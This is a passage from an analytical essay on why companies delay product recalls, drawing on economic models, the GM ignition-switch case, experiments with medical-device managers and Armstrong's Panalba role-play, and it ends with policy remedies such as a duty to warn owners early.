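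Older American records fit the simpler model better. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998 and found that manufacturers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls, while NHTSA tended to initiate larger ones. This is only indirect evidence about delay, because a company can initiate a recall itself and still do it late.

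Mao and colleagues also found that a company inclined to delay makes less effort to investigate, and that its effort falls further as a recall becomes more likely. The penalty in the model depends on how long the company waits after identifying the defect, so a quick diagnosis means the delay is counted from an earlier date. For the same reason, a company that notices a defect earlier may not recall the product any sooner, according to an earlier summary of *Before It's Too Late*.

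American law has a similar weakness if the five-day reporting deadline starts only when the company itself decides that a safety defect exists. Under NHTSA's stricter reading, the deadline starts when the company should have known of the defect, which removes much of the advantage of investigating slowly.

Mao and colleagues report that data from the car industry support their predictions. *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"* (Lin, 2023) describes the test in a 2018 version of their work, the study that linked only early recalls to lower sales. The test covered 529 car models sold in the United States between January 2012 and August 2015. The researchers compared the change in sales after a recall with the change over the same months for models without a recall.

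This comparison supports one of the model's main assumptions, that companies lose more sales when they recall early, but it does not show that any company delayed a recall for that reason. The period also includes 2014, when GM alone recalled more than 20 million vehicles in the first half of the year, and customers may have reacted differently during a scandal.

The paper suggests that governments could supervise companies more closely, require more disclosure and design penalties better. One proposal is to penalise a company for prolonging its investigation as well as for withholding the result. This is hard to enforce because the regulator has to estimate how long an honest investigation would have taken. A fixed fine for proven deception, such as hiding reports or secretly changing a part, is easier to apply but would not deter a company that stood to gain more than the fine.

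### What managers do in experiments

These models treat a company as a single person who knows the odds and wants to make the most profit. In practice, managers decide on recalls with incomplete information, and their habits of thought influence their decisions.

Ball, Shah and Donohue ran a randomised experiment with 167 managers at a large American medical-device company. They varied whether a physician could detect the defect before using the device, and whether the manager understood its root cause. Managers were less likely to recall a device if physicians could detect the defect, and more likely to recall it if they themselves understood the root cause. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited online.

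A further study with 372 online participants examined the reasons. People judged a detectable defect less likely to hurt patients, and this influenced them more than the cost of the recall did. Knowing the root cause affected their decisions at least partly through cost. According to Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018), understanding the cause can make a recall cheaper, which gives managers a financial as well as a technical reason to wait until they know it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, does not require them to wait.

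American law doesn't require carmakers to find the cause of a defect before recalling cars, but in the ignition switch case GM waited until it had. The experiment suggests that technically minded people often do this. They may wait because an engineer who recalls a product before understanding the defect might later have to admit that the fix was wrong.

Relying on physicians can be reasonable, because a defect that they usually catch is less dangerous, but companies err if they assume that physicians will always catch it. If physicians catch 95 percent of 2,000 faulty devices, 100 still reach patients. Donohue suggested that carmakers may also trust dealers to catch faults before a car is sold. GM and Tesla relied on drivers, who are much less well placed to guard against a defect. GM's engineers assumed that the driver of a stalled Cobalt could steer it to the roadside, and Tesla expected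 drivers to watch over Autopilot.

The managers also took a three-question test of whether they tend to answer by intuition or stop to reflect. Reflective managers recalled products less often. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, Ball suggested that they may suffer from "analysis-paralysis" and look for too much data. Intuitive managers responded more to other influences, including their work experience and how they saw the company's relationship with the regulator.

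The finding about reflection is weaker than the other two. The researchers could randomly assign defects to managers but could not randomly assign how reflective the managers were, and reflective managers may differ in other respects. Recalling fewer products also doesn't show that they decided badly, since some of the recalls they avoided might have been unnecessary. All 167 managers worked for one company, and their choices had no consequences for patients or careers. The online participants make it less likely that the results reflect that company's culture, but few of them have probably ever handled a recall.

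In the medical-device experiment, much of the managers' hesitation came from uncertainty. A much older experiment tested people who knew the product was dangerous. In *Social irresponsibility in management* (1977), J. Scott Armstrong had groups play the board of a drug company whose antibiotic, Panalba, the authorities wanted to ban. None of the 57 groups in the control condition withdrew the drug, and 79 percent chose to fight the ban by legal, political and other means. When Armstrong described that decision in a questionnaire, 97 percent of respondents called it irresponsible.

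He then changed the board members' role, telling some participants that they should represent everyone with an interest in the company and placing others on boards that included representatives of different groups. Both sets of participants also received information about how each decision would affect shareholders, employees and customers. Only 22 percent of these 116 groups made the highly irresponsible choice. The whole study involved almost 2,000 people in ten countries.

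The drop from 79 to 22 percent is too large to be chance, but the new role and the extra information were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Participants were also role-playing and may have exaggerated how ruthless a board is supposed to be. Still, ordinary people defended a product they had reason to think was deadly when they believed this was their job. A company could try Armstrong's remedy cheaply by giving someone on its recall committee the sole task of speaking for customers.

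### Confusion or calculation

The most serious objection to the economic models is that big companies are often too disorganized to calculate anything. Valukas blamed GM's delay mainly on engineers who did not understand how the company's airbags worked. Ni and Huang treat a recall as a problem the company has to solve, which would explain why they found longer delays for design flaws and for defects in suppliers' parts. Cho and colleagues cite a study of toy recalls that also found longer delays for design flaws.

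Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls when they had long-term debt to refinance. They had issued that debt years earlier, so its due date had nothing to do with how hard the defect was to recognise and diagnose. NHTSA did not time its investigations around the debt either. Confusion is therefore not the whole explanation for delays. Lenders might well demand a higher interest rate just after a huge recall, so a company has an obvious reason to borrow first and announce later.

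Xie's result is better evidence that companies calculate their delays than a model alone can provide, because it is based on what companies did. There is weaker support for the theory in *Hiding in the Herd* that companies wait for a rival to recall first. Neither shows how much of a typical delay is deliberate. A company might be really confused for a year, then hold back a finished recall for a few weeks.

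The two explanations also overlap. If Mao and colleagues are right, a company with a reason to delay will spend less on finding out what is wrong, and its managers can truthfully say they didn't know. GM's engineers were confused about the airbags in 2005, but the company had little to gain from studying the subject thoroughly, given its position on stalling at the time. Confusion explains much less of the delay after the tests of May 2012.

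The distinction matters for policy because penalties work poorly on a company that doesn't recognise the danger. Suppose the company in the first example puts the chance of a defect at 5 percent when the evidence supports 30 percent. The most it would spend on an immediate repair falls from $2.1 million to about $260,000, so it would delay even the $500,000 wireless fix. The expected penalty needed to bring forward the dealer repair rises from $158 million to more than $1.3 billion. Making sure engineers see the crash reports would do more good than any fine Congress is likely to authorise.

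A duty to warn owners early could help with both problems. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2009) models a company that learns of a risk after selling a product and can offer to buy it back. Even when the company is strictly liable for injuries, it offers too little, and owners continue to use the product too much. A rule that treats failure to warn owners as negligence corrects this. The model concerns buybacks, while car owners are entitled to a free repair. A warning is still useful to owners waiting for a repair.

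In the first example, suppose letters to a million owners would cost $1 million and halve the injuries during the year of waiting. With a 30 percent chance of a defect, the company can expect to save only $750,000 in liability, so it won't send them voluntarily. If the full harm is $200 million, the letters are worth $30 million to the people in the cars. GM sent its 2005 advice about key chains only to dealers.
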